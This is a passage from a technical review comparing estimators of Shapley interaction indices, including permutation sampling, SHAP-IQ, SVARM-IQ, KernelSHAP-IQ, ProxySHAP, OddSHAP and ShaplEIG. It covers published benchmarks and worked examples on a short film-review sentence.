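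However, Faith-Shap's lead was largest on the bank data, where the penalty was only 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻³ on the reviews. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain that lead.

For someone who has no preference between the indices and wants accurate pair scores from about a thousand evaluations, the experiment provides a good reason to choose Faith-Shap. For someone who wants the STI, it shows only how long permutation sampling takes.

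### STI: one sampling method against another

A fairer test keeps the index fixed and changes only the estimator. For the STI, such tests exist only between sampling methods.

In the SHAP-IQ paper, Fumagalli and colleagues compared SHAP-IQ with permutation sampling on 50 film reviews of 14 words each, using DistilBERT with outputs between −1 and 1. SHAP-IQ had a clearly lower error for triples at k = 3.

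Their count of evaluations, which ignores the reuse of outputs within an ordering, exaggerates the gap. For triples it comes to 2,912 per ordering, whereas the first ordering really needs 470 and each later one at most 363. A budget of 6,000 therefore covers 16 orderings instead of two, which would cut the MSE of permutation sampling to about an eighth. SHAP-IQ might still win, but the published curves cannot settle it. (The largest budget in the test, 16,384, is also the number of coalitions of 14 words, so at that point one could simply compute the exact scores.)

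Kolpaczki and colleagues compared three sampling methods for the STI on ResNet18, an image classifier, with each image divided into 14 regions. Over 50 runs, SVARM-IQ had a lower error than both SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling. They also describe permutation sampling as needing 2ᵏ evaluations per group, so the same objection probably applies to the comparison with permutation sampling. The objection does not affect SVARM-IQ's lead over SHAP-IQ, since both use each sampled coalition for every score.

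### SII and Faith-Shap: regression against sampling

SVARM-IQ was also the best of the three sampling methods for the SII. Kolpaczki and colleagues tested it for pairs and triples, on DistilBERT with 14 words and on a vision transformer with 16 image patches. They left open whether regression, which performed well for Faith-Shap, would also perform well for the SII and the STI.

Fumagalli and colleagues answered this for the SII later the same year by comparing KernelSHAP-IQ with all three sampling methods. It clearly outperformed them on two tabular datasets, one with a neural network that predicts Californian house prices from 8 features and the other with an XGBoost model that predicts bike rentals from 12. The house-price result matters little in practice, because 8 features have only 256 coalitions, which can all be evaluated.

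On film reviews of 14 words, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ did about equally well for pairs, and KernelSHAP-IQ did better for triples. The "inconsistent" variant was often the most accurate at small budgets, especially on a synthetic function with 20 features, but it fell behind as the budget grew.

For Faith-Shap, regression had a lower error than SHAP-IQ on DistilBERT and a lower error than SVARM-IQ on ResNet18. The DistilBERT test used ordinary weighted least squares, so regression's advantage does not depend on the L1 penalty. But SHAP-IQ had the lower error on a synthetic function with 30 features.

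| Index | Input | Group size | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STI | reviews, 14 words | triples | SHAP-IQ (permutation sampling overcharged) |
| STI | images, 14 regions | – | SVARM-IQ |
| SII | house prices, 8 features | pairs | KernelSHAP-IQ, both variants |
| SII | bike rentals, 12 features | pairs | KernelSHAP-IQ, both variants |
| SII | reviews, 14 words | pairs | KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ |
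| SII | reviews, 14 words | triples | KernelSHAP-IQ |
| Faith-Shap | reviews, 14 words | triples | regression |
| Faith-Shap | images, 14 regions | – | regression |
| Faith-Shap | synthetic, 30 features | pairs | SHAP-IQ |

Neither STI row includes a kernel estimator. The results for the other two indices make it plausible that one would do well on short texts, but those results come from estimating different quantities.

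### The best method depends on the application

The *shapiq* benchmark covers a wider range of problems, with 100 value functions from 11 kinds of application. Muschalik and colleagues ran the library's estimators on these and assessed the estimates of Shapley values and of the SII for pairs and triples. They used MSE and the share of the five strongest scores that each method found. They did not assess estimates of the STI, for which the library offered only SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling.

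Kernel estimators did best at explaining single predictions and model uncertainty, and at measuring feature importance in unlabeled data. Stratified estimators such as SVARM-IQ did best at valuing training data and at choosing models for an ensemble. Permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ usually ranked in the middle.

Muschalik and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strongly v depends on coalition size. In data valuation, the features are training examples and v is the accuracy of a model trained on them. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of examples, so coalitions of the same size have similar values, and averaging within each size removes much of the noise. When the features are words, removing one can change the prediction sharply, so v depends less on coalition size.

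The Möbius coefficients also differ. In the examples the paper shows, single predictions consist mostly of effects of small groups, while data valuation has strong effects of large groups, which a regression on singles and pairs cannot fit. This favours kernel estimators for explaining a neural network's predictions, provided that the network's effects are mostly those of small groups.

### When all effects are single or pairwise

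A longer version of the film sentence shows where the differences come from. Suppose it has 15 removable words, of which only "not", "very" and "good" have any effect. We leave out the three-way effect for now so that the STI and Faith-Shap give the same pair scores at k = 2.

Permutation sampling gives all 105 pair scores from a single ordering, because the joint effect of a pair is the same in every context. This takes 1 + n + C(n, 2) = 121 evaluations. The Faith-Shap regression, which has 121 coefficients, also gives every score exactly from the same 121 coalitions.

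The two methods give the same pair scores for any network when they use only the coalitions from one ordering. The regression has as many coefficients as outputs, so it fits every output exactly, including the four that make up each pair's discrete derivative. The pair's coefficient is the discrete derivative of the fitted formula, so it equals the network's discrete derivative computed from those four outputs, which is the permutation estimate. The methods differ only when there are more data. Permutation sampling then averages a separate exact fit for each ordering, while the regression makes a single approximate fit to all the outputs.

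SHAP-IQ still has random error in this example. With 2,000 evaluations, split as before into 242 exact ones and 1,758 random draws, its MSE averaged over the 105 pairs is about 0.0015. It needs about 2,900 evaluations to bring the MSE below 0.001, whereas the other two methods have no error after 121.

### Adding a three-way effect

When the three-way effect of −0.3 is restored, each of the three pairs receives all of it in a third of the orderings in permutation sampling. Each pair's estimate from one ordering therefore has a variance of 0.3² × (1/3) × (2/3) = 0.02. The other 102 pairs still have no error.

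The Faith-Shap regression converges to scores for these pairs that are each 0.05 away from the STI, a squared bias of 0.0025. Permutation sampling has the same expected squared error after eight orderings (0.02/8 = 0.0025), which take about 850 evaluations. With more orderings, its expected error for the STI falls below the regression's squared bias, which more evaluations do not reduce. The crossover stays at eight orderings however strong the three-way effect is, because the variance and the squared bias both grow with the square of its strength.

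The regression looks much better when measured against its own target. The Faith-Shap formula differs from the network's output by at most 0.05 on any coalition, so a different sample changes the fitted scores only slightly. A regression with the STI weights derived earlier would converge to the right scores, but its formula differs from the network's output by 0.1 on some coalitions. It would probably need more evaluations than the Faith-Shap regression to reach the same accuracy, so even a kernel estimator designed for the STI might need more than the 887 evaluations in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues.

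With 2,000 evaluations, permutation sampling completes 19 orderings and has an average MSE of 0.00003 over all pairs, compared with about 0.0017 for SHAP-IQ. However, the example favors permutation sampling because only three pairs have joint effects that depend on context.

The BERT experiment gives a rough idea of how much joint effects vary in a real network. If about 25 orderings bring the average MSE to 0.001, the joint effect of a typical pair has a variance of about 0.025 across contexts, some 40 times the average of 0.0006 in the film example. At 2,000 evaluations, permutation sampling would then have an MSE of about 0.0013 on the BERT reviews. SHAP-IQ would match that if the outputs typically differed from v(∅) by about 0.37, which is quite possible for a classifier. So neither sampling method has an obvious advantage for pairs in short reviews.

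### When kernel estimators lose

A regression needs at least as many evaluations as it has coefficients, unless an L1 penalty lowers that requirement. For pairs among 60 features, the minimum is 1,831 evaluations. Permutation sampling for the STI needs no fewer, because one complete ordering also takes 1,831.

SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ can produce estimates from smaller samples, but those estimates may be too inaccurate to be useful. With 60 features, 1,000 random draws and outputs between −1 and 1, SHAP-IQ's worst-case MSE for a pair's STI is about 0.25, which corresponds to an error of 0.5 in a single score. At such a budget, grouping the words into fewer features is usually better than switching estimators.

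More features also allow more effects that the regression cannot represent. SHAP-IQ beat the regression on the synthetic function with 30 features and 50 random joint effects, which have strengths between 0 and 1 and involve feature groups of all sizes. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude from this result that no method is best everywhere, but they do not explain the reversal.

The shape of the function probably explains this. A joint effect of 15 features appears only when all 15 are present, so most effects are missing from a typical coalition. On average, the output is about 0.8 with half the features and about 25 with all of them. A formula with only single and pair terms rises too gradually to follow this jump, so the regression leaves large residuals. SHAP-IQ evaluates every coalition of the largest sizes, and most of its random draws come from sizes where the outputs are small.

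A high explanation order multiplies the number of coefficients, but this is not a problem if the input is short enough. With 14 words and k = 3, the Faith-Shap regression has 470 coefficients and 16,384 possible coalitions to fit them to, and it performed best in that comparison. KernelSHAP-IQ also carries errors from each order into the next, so a budget that is adequate for pairs may be too small for triples.

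## Can surrogate models and adaptive sampling cut the cost further?

A regression on groups of features needs one coefficient for every group, including those with no effect. Surrogate methods instead fit a more flexible model, usually a set of decision trees, that contains only the terms that improve its fit to the sampled outputs. Adaptive methods use earlier outputs to decide which coalition to evaluate next. Published tests show large gains for Shapley values and, with surrogates, for the Shapley interaction index (SII), but none measures the error of Shapley-Taylor (STI) estimates.

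### Explaining a cheap model instead

Suppose an estimator has run the network on m coalitions and fitted a surrogate model g to the outputs. By linearity, every interaction score of the network splits into two parts:

score of v = score of g + score of (v − g).

If g has a simple structure, the first part can be computed exactly without further model evaluations. The second part is the score of the residuals, the differences between the network's outputs and the surrogate's. An estimator can leave this part out, which usually biases the result, or estimate it from the m outputs it already has.

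### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that a few Fourier coefficients are enough to describe v. The Fourier form of a value function is

v(T) = Σ F(C) · (−1)^c,

where the sum runs over all groups C and c is the number of members of C that are present in T. SPEX picks its coalitions so that a decoding algorithm, of the kind that corrects errors in transmitted data, can locate the large coefficients. ProxySPEX finds them with fewer evaluations by fitting trees first. Thies and colleagues describe its steps:

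1. Draw coalitions and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 95% of the sum of their squares.
4. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the outputs by a regression that penalises large values.

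The Möbius coefficient m(S) is (−2)^s times the sum of F(C) over all groups C that contain S. Any index that can be written in terms of Möbius coefficients, including the STI, can therefore be computed from the values of F.

The third step saves computation but can lose real effects. In the two-word version of network A, the Fourier coefficients are 0.1 for the empty group, 0.35 for "not", −0.05 for "good" and −0.3 for the pair. The 95% rule drops the coefficient of "good", which lowers that word's STI score from 0.7 to 0.6 and leaves the pair's score at −1.2. Raising the threshold only partly helps. On one dataset with 85 features, a threshold of 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients.

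### RegressionMSR and ProxySHAP

RegressionMSR, which Witter, Liu and Musco published in 2025, also fits trees, but it adds an estimate of what the trees missed. For this it applies maximum sample reuse, the weighted average behind SHAP-IQ, to the residuals. It gives scores only to single features. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, extends the idea to groups:

1. Draw m coalitions, with every size from 0 to n equally likely, and run the model on them.
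2. Fit XGBoost trees to the outputs.
3. Compute the exact interaction scores of the trees.
4. If the correction is likely to help, estimate the scores of the residuals by maximum sample reuse and add them.

The fourth step makes the estimator consistent. Without it, the scores can still be wrong after the model has been evaluated on all 2ⁿ coalitions, because the trees may not fit every output exactly.

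The third step goes through the trees leaf by leaf. A coalition reaches a leaf with output c if it contains every feature in a set R and none in a set L. Such a leaf is a combination of unanimity games. For example, "'good' present and 'not' absent" is the unanimity game of "good" minus the unanimity game of "not" and "good". Adding up the scores of these games gives the leaf's contribution to the score of a group S:

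c · Σ (−1)^(u + i) · C(l − u, i) · q(r + u + i),

where i runs from 0 to l − u, r and l are the sizes of R and L, and u is the number of members of S in L. The contribution is zero if S has a member outside both sets. The choice of index affects only q(t), the share of a t-feature Möbius coefficient that the index gives to S.

For the STI of a group of size k, q(t) is 1/C(t, k), and the sum reduces to the beta-function formula given earlier for decision trees. For groups smaller than k, the leaf contributes (−1)ᵘ · c if S contains all of R, and zero otherwise.

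### A tree for the film sentence

A small tree for the three-word sentence might first check whether "good" is present and, if so, whether "not" is. It has three leaves, and the output of each is the average of network A's outputs for the coalitions that reach it. These are the contributions to the STI at k = 2:

| Leaf | Output | Score of "good" | Score of "not", "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" absent | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
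| "good" present, "not" absent | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| both present | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Whole tree | | 0.85 | −1.45 |
| Network A | | 0.7 | −1.3 |

The tree's other scores are all zero. With only three leaves, the tree captures the negation but exaggerates it somewhat and misses the small effects of "very".

A residual is the network's output minus the tree's. For "good" alone, the network gives 0.8 and the tree 0.9, so the residual is −0.1. Over all eight coalitions, the residuals have an STI of 0.15 for "not" and "good", which is exactly the difference between the network's STI of −1.3 and the tree's −1.45.

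The earlier hand calculation with SHAP-IQ had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.20 over the three pairs, compared with 0.014 for the tree alone. Applying the same SHAP-IQ scheme to the residuals and adding the result to the tree's scores lowers the MSE to 0.002, because the residuals are much smaller than the outputs. This comparison favors the tree because its leaf averages use all eight outputs, while a real surrogate would be fitted only to the sampled ones.

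### When the correction does harm

The correction removes the surrogate's bias but adds sampling noise. It pays off only if the noise is smaller than the bias.

The variance bound for maximum sample reuse grows with the order k. Suppose there are 15 features, no residual exceeds 0.1, and the correction uses 2,000 independent draws. The typical error of an STI score is then at most about 0.006 at k = 1, 0.02 at k = 2 and 0.06 at k = 3. If the surrogate's own scores are off by 0.03, the correction should improve the pairs but could make the triples worse.

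Thies and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared estimates with and without the correction on 32 tabular datasets. The correction reliably improved estimates of Shapley values. For the SII of pairs, it helped with up to 90 features given a large budget of around 35,000 evaluations. For triples, it made estimates worse above 30 features, even with large budgets. They recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations m is far greater than n^(k−1). With 100 features and k = 3, that means far more than 10,000 evaluations.

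The limit may be lower for the STI, because its worst-case variance is higher than the SII's. Evaluating the smallest coalitions exactly would offset part of the difference.

ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them. Because the trees were fitted to these coalitions, the residuals are smaller there than elsewhere, and the variance bound no longer strictly applies. Splitting the coalitions between fitting and correction would avoid this, but it gave less accurate scores in the tests.

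### ProxySHAP's benchmark

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, usually with 30 inputs from each. They compared its relative MSE for pairs and triples with that of KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling. ProxySHAP had the lowest error on most datasets and budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. The main exception was pairs at large budgets on inputs with roughly 30 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had the lowest error. A version of ProxySHAP that replaces the trees with a regression on groups was also competitive on smaller problems.

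By default, XGBoost fits 100 trees with at most six splits per path. Fitting 2,000 trees with at most three splits per path gave lower errors at small budgets, and at every budget on inputs with more than 1,000 features.

The comparison with ProxySPEX may understate how well that method performs in normal use. The standard software version of ProxySPEX tunes its trees, but Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same untuned XGBoost trees. This isolates the differences in what each method does after the trees are fitted.

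Experiments on the image–text model CLIP covered 200 images and captions with 60 to 72 features each, using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. ProxySHAP did better on insertion and deletion than both ProxySPEX and the regression that FIxLIP normally uses. The regression is at a disadvantage with few calls because for 72 features it has 2,629 coefficients, which 1,000 outputs cannot determine. In a separate test with 100 to 10,000 calls, ProxySHAP's advantage in R² was also at the smaller budgets. Nobody can compute exact scores for inputs of this size, so these tests measure how well the explanations predict CLIP's behaviour, not the error in the estimates.

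All these results concern the SII, the Banzhaf interaction index and, for CLIP, a Banzhaf counterpart of Faith-Shap. Thies and colleagues derive the STI formula in an appendix but report no accuracy results for it.

### Trees that explain trees

A tree surrogate has an advantage when the model it explains is also made of trees. If v replaces missing features with values from background examples, as in these tests, then v for an XGBoost model is exactly a sum of decision trees that split on whether features are present. The surrogate therefore has the right form for an XGBoost model, but not for a neural network.

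Thies and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that ProxySHAP keeps its lead on other kinds of model, including TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. The 54 datasets divide as follows:

| Explained model | Datasets | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 22 | 12–25 |
| Image and text networks | 6 | 14–25 |
| Graph neural networks | 2 | 25 and 35 |
| Tree ensembles | 24 | 30–1,776 |

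This is a good answer for inputs of up to 25 features, because none of the models explained there are trees. It is much weaker above 25 features, where the only other evidence comes from one graph dataset, CLIP, and synthetic functions with 70 or 90 features but at most 30 joint effects. The results for more than 1,000 features all come from tree ensembles, because those are the models with exact scores available.

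There is also evidence that neural networks are harder to approximate. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method for Shapley values that treats all effects of five or more features as zero. On an XGBoost model with 30 features, the method's MSE was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest of all the methods tested. On DistilBERT it was 1.6 × 10⁻³, about 35 times that of their own estimator. Effects of five or more features therefore seem to matter more in the language model. A surrogate built from trees with at most three splits along a path cannot represent effects of more than three features, so it would leave them in the residuals.

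### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, an estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues, gives only Shapley values. Shapley values depend only on the odd part of v, which is half the difference between v(T) and v of T's complement. The Fourier expansion of the odd part contains only terms for groups with an odd number of members. OddSHAP therefore samples coalitions in complementary pairs and uses ProxySPEX to select the odd-sized groups with the largest Fourier coefficients for its regression.

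By default, the regression has one term for every ten evaluations. If there are too few evaluations for that, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees. At 10,000 evaluations, the extra groups cut the error to at most a sixth of the error of Leverage SHAP, which uses only single features. Adding too many groups made the estimates worse.

The table gives the MSE of Shapley values in units of 10⁻⁵, at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The first two models are neural networks, and the other two are XGBoost.

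| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 words | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 |
| Trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 70 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight problems in the study, but it led by a wide margin only on tree models. On the two neural networks, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP. Without RegressionMSR's residual correction, the tree surrogates were less accurate than Leverage SHAP on seven of the eight problems, so a flexible surrogate is not enough by itself. On DistilBERT, the correction reduced the trees' error by a factor of about 12.

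### Choosing the next coalition

The estimators so far fix their sampling rule in advance and treat all coalitions of the same size alike. ShaplEIG chooses each coalition based on the outputs it already has. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the output for every coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. For each feature, the surrogate learns how much the output tends to change when that feature is added or removed. If removing "very" hardly changes the output, then two coalitions that differ only in "very" have nearly the same output, and evaluating the second adds little information.

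At each step, ShaplEIG calculates how much each candidate evaluation would reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together, and runs the model on the best one. Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features and at most 512 evaluations. ShaplEIG had the lowest error, or close to it, at almost every budget. Choosing the coalition whose output was most uncertain worked poorly, often worse than choosing at random, because an uncertain output may have little effect on the Shapley values.

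ShapleyOG, from November 2026, applies the same idea to only the odd part of v and evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs. On average, it had about the same error as ShaplEIG with a small fraction of the overhead. Rundel and colleagues ran it on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, mostly at budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. On average, it had the lowest error at every budget, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

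The advantage was less consistent on small inputs. ShapleyOG ranked first in every run on the five problems with more than 60 features, but the models in all five were tree ensembles. On 14-word film reviews, its average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 at 256 evaluations and 1.7 at 8,192, which is half of all coalitions. For an image classifier whose inputs were divided into 14 regions, it was first or nearly first throughout. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of v cause this difference.

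### What would carry over to the Shapley-Taylor index

Tree surrogates are the easiest to adapt to the STI, because fitting the trees does not depend on the index. An STI version of ProxySHAP should compute the scores below order k directly from small coalitions and use the trees only for the top order. It should also give small coalitions more weight in the fit, since errors on them affect the STI most. An ordinary fit to coalitions of all sizes might suit the SII better than the STI.

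OddSHAP's restriction to the odd part of v does not carry over to pairwise interactions. At k = 2, a pair's SII depends only on the even part of v, which is the average of v(T) and v of T's complement. Its STI depends on both parts, because the STI gives small contexts more weight than large ones. Averaging the STI weights for contexts of t and n − 2 − t features gives the SII weight, so the even part contributes the pair's SII and the odd part contributes the difference between the two indices. For "not" and "good" in the film sentence, the even part contributes −1.35 and the odd part +0.05. A version of OddSHAP restricted to the even part could therefore estimate the SII of pairs, but it would converge to the wrong STI scores.

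ShaplEIG's selection rule only requires the scores to be linear in v, as the STI is, so one could use the same Gaussian process to calculate which evaluation is most informative about the pair scores. This would take much more computation, however. With 60 features, the method would have to track the uncertainty of 1,770 pair scores and their correlations instead of 60 Shapley values, and it could not reduce the work by using only the odd part, as ShapleyOG does.

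A first test of these ideas would need no new model evaluations, because the *shapiq* library already stores every output for text and image problems with up to 16 features. One could compute the exact STI scores from these outputs and compare a tree surrogate with permutation sampling and SVARM-IQ at equal budgets.
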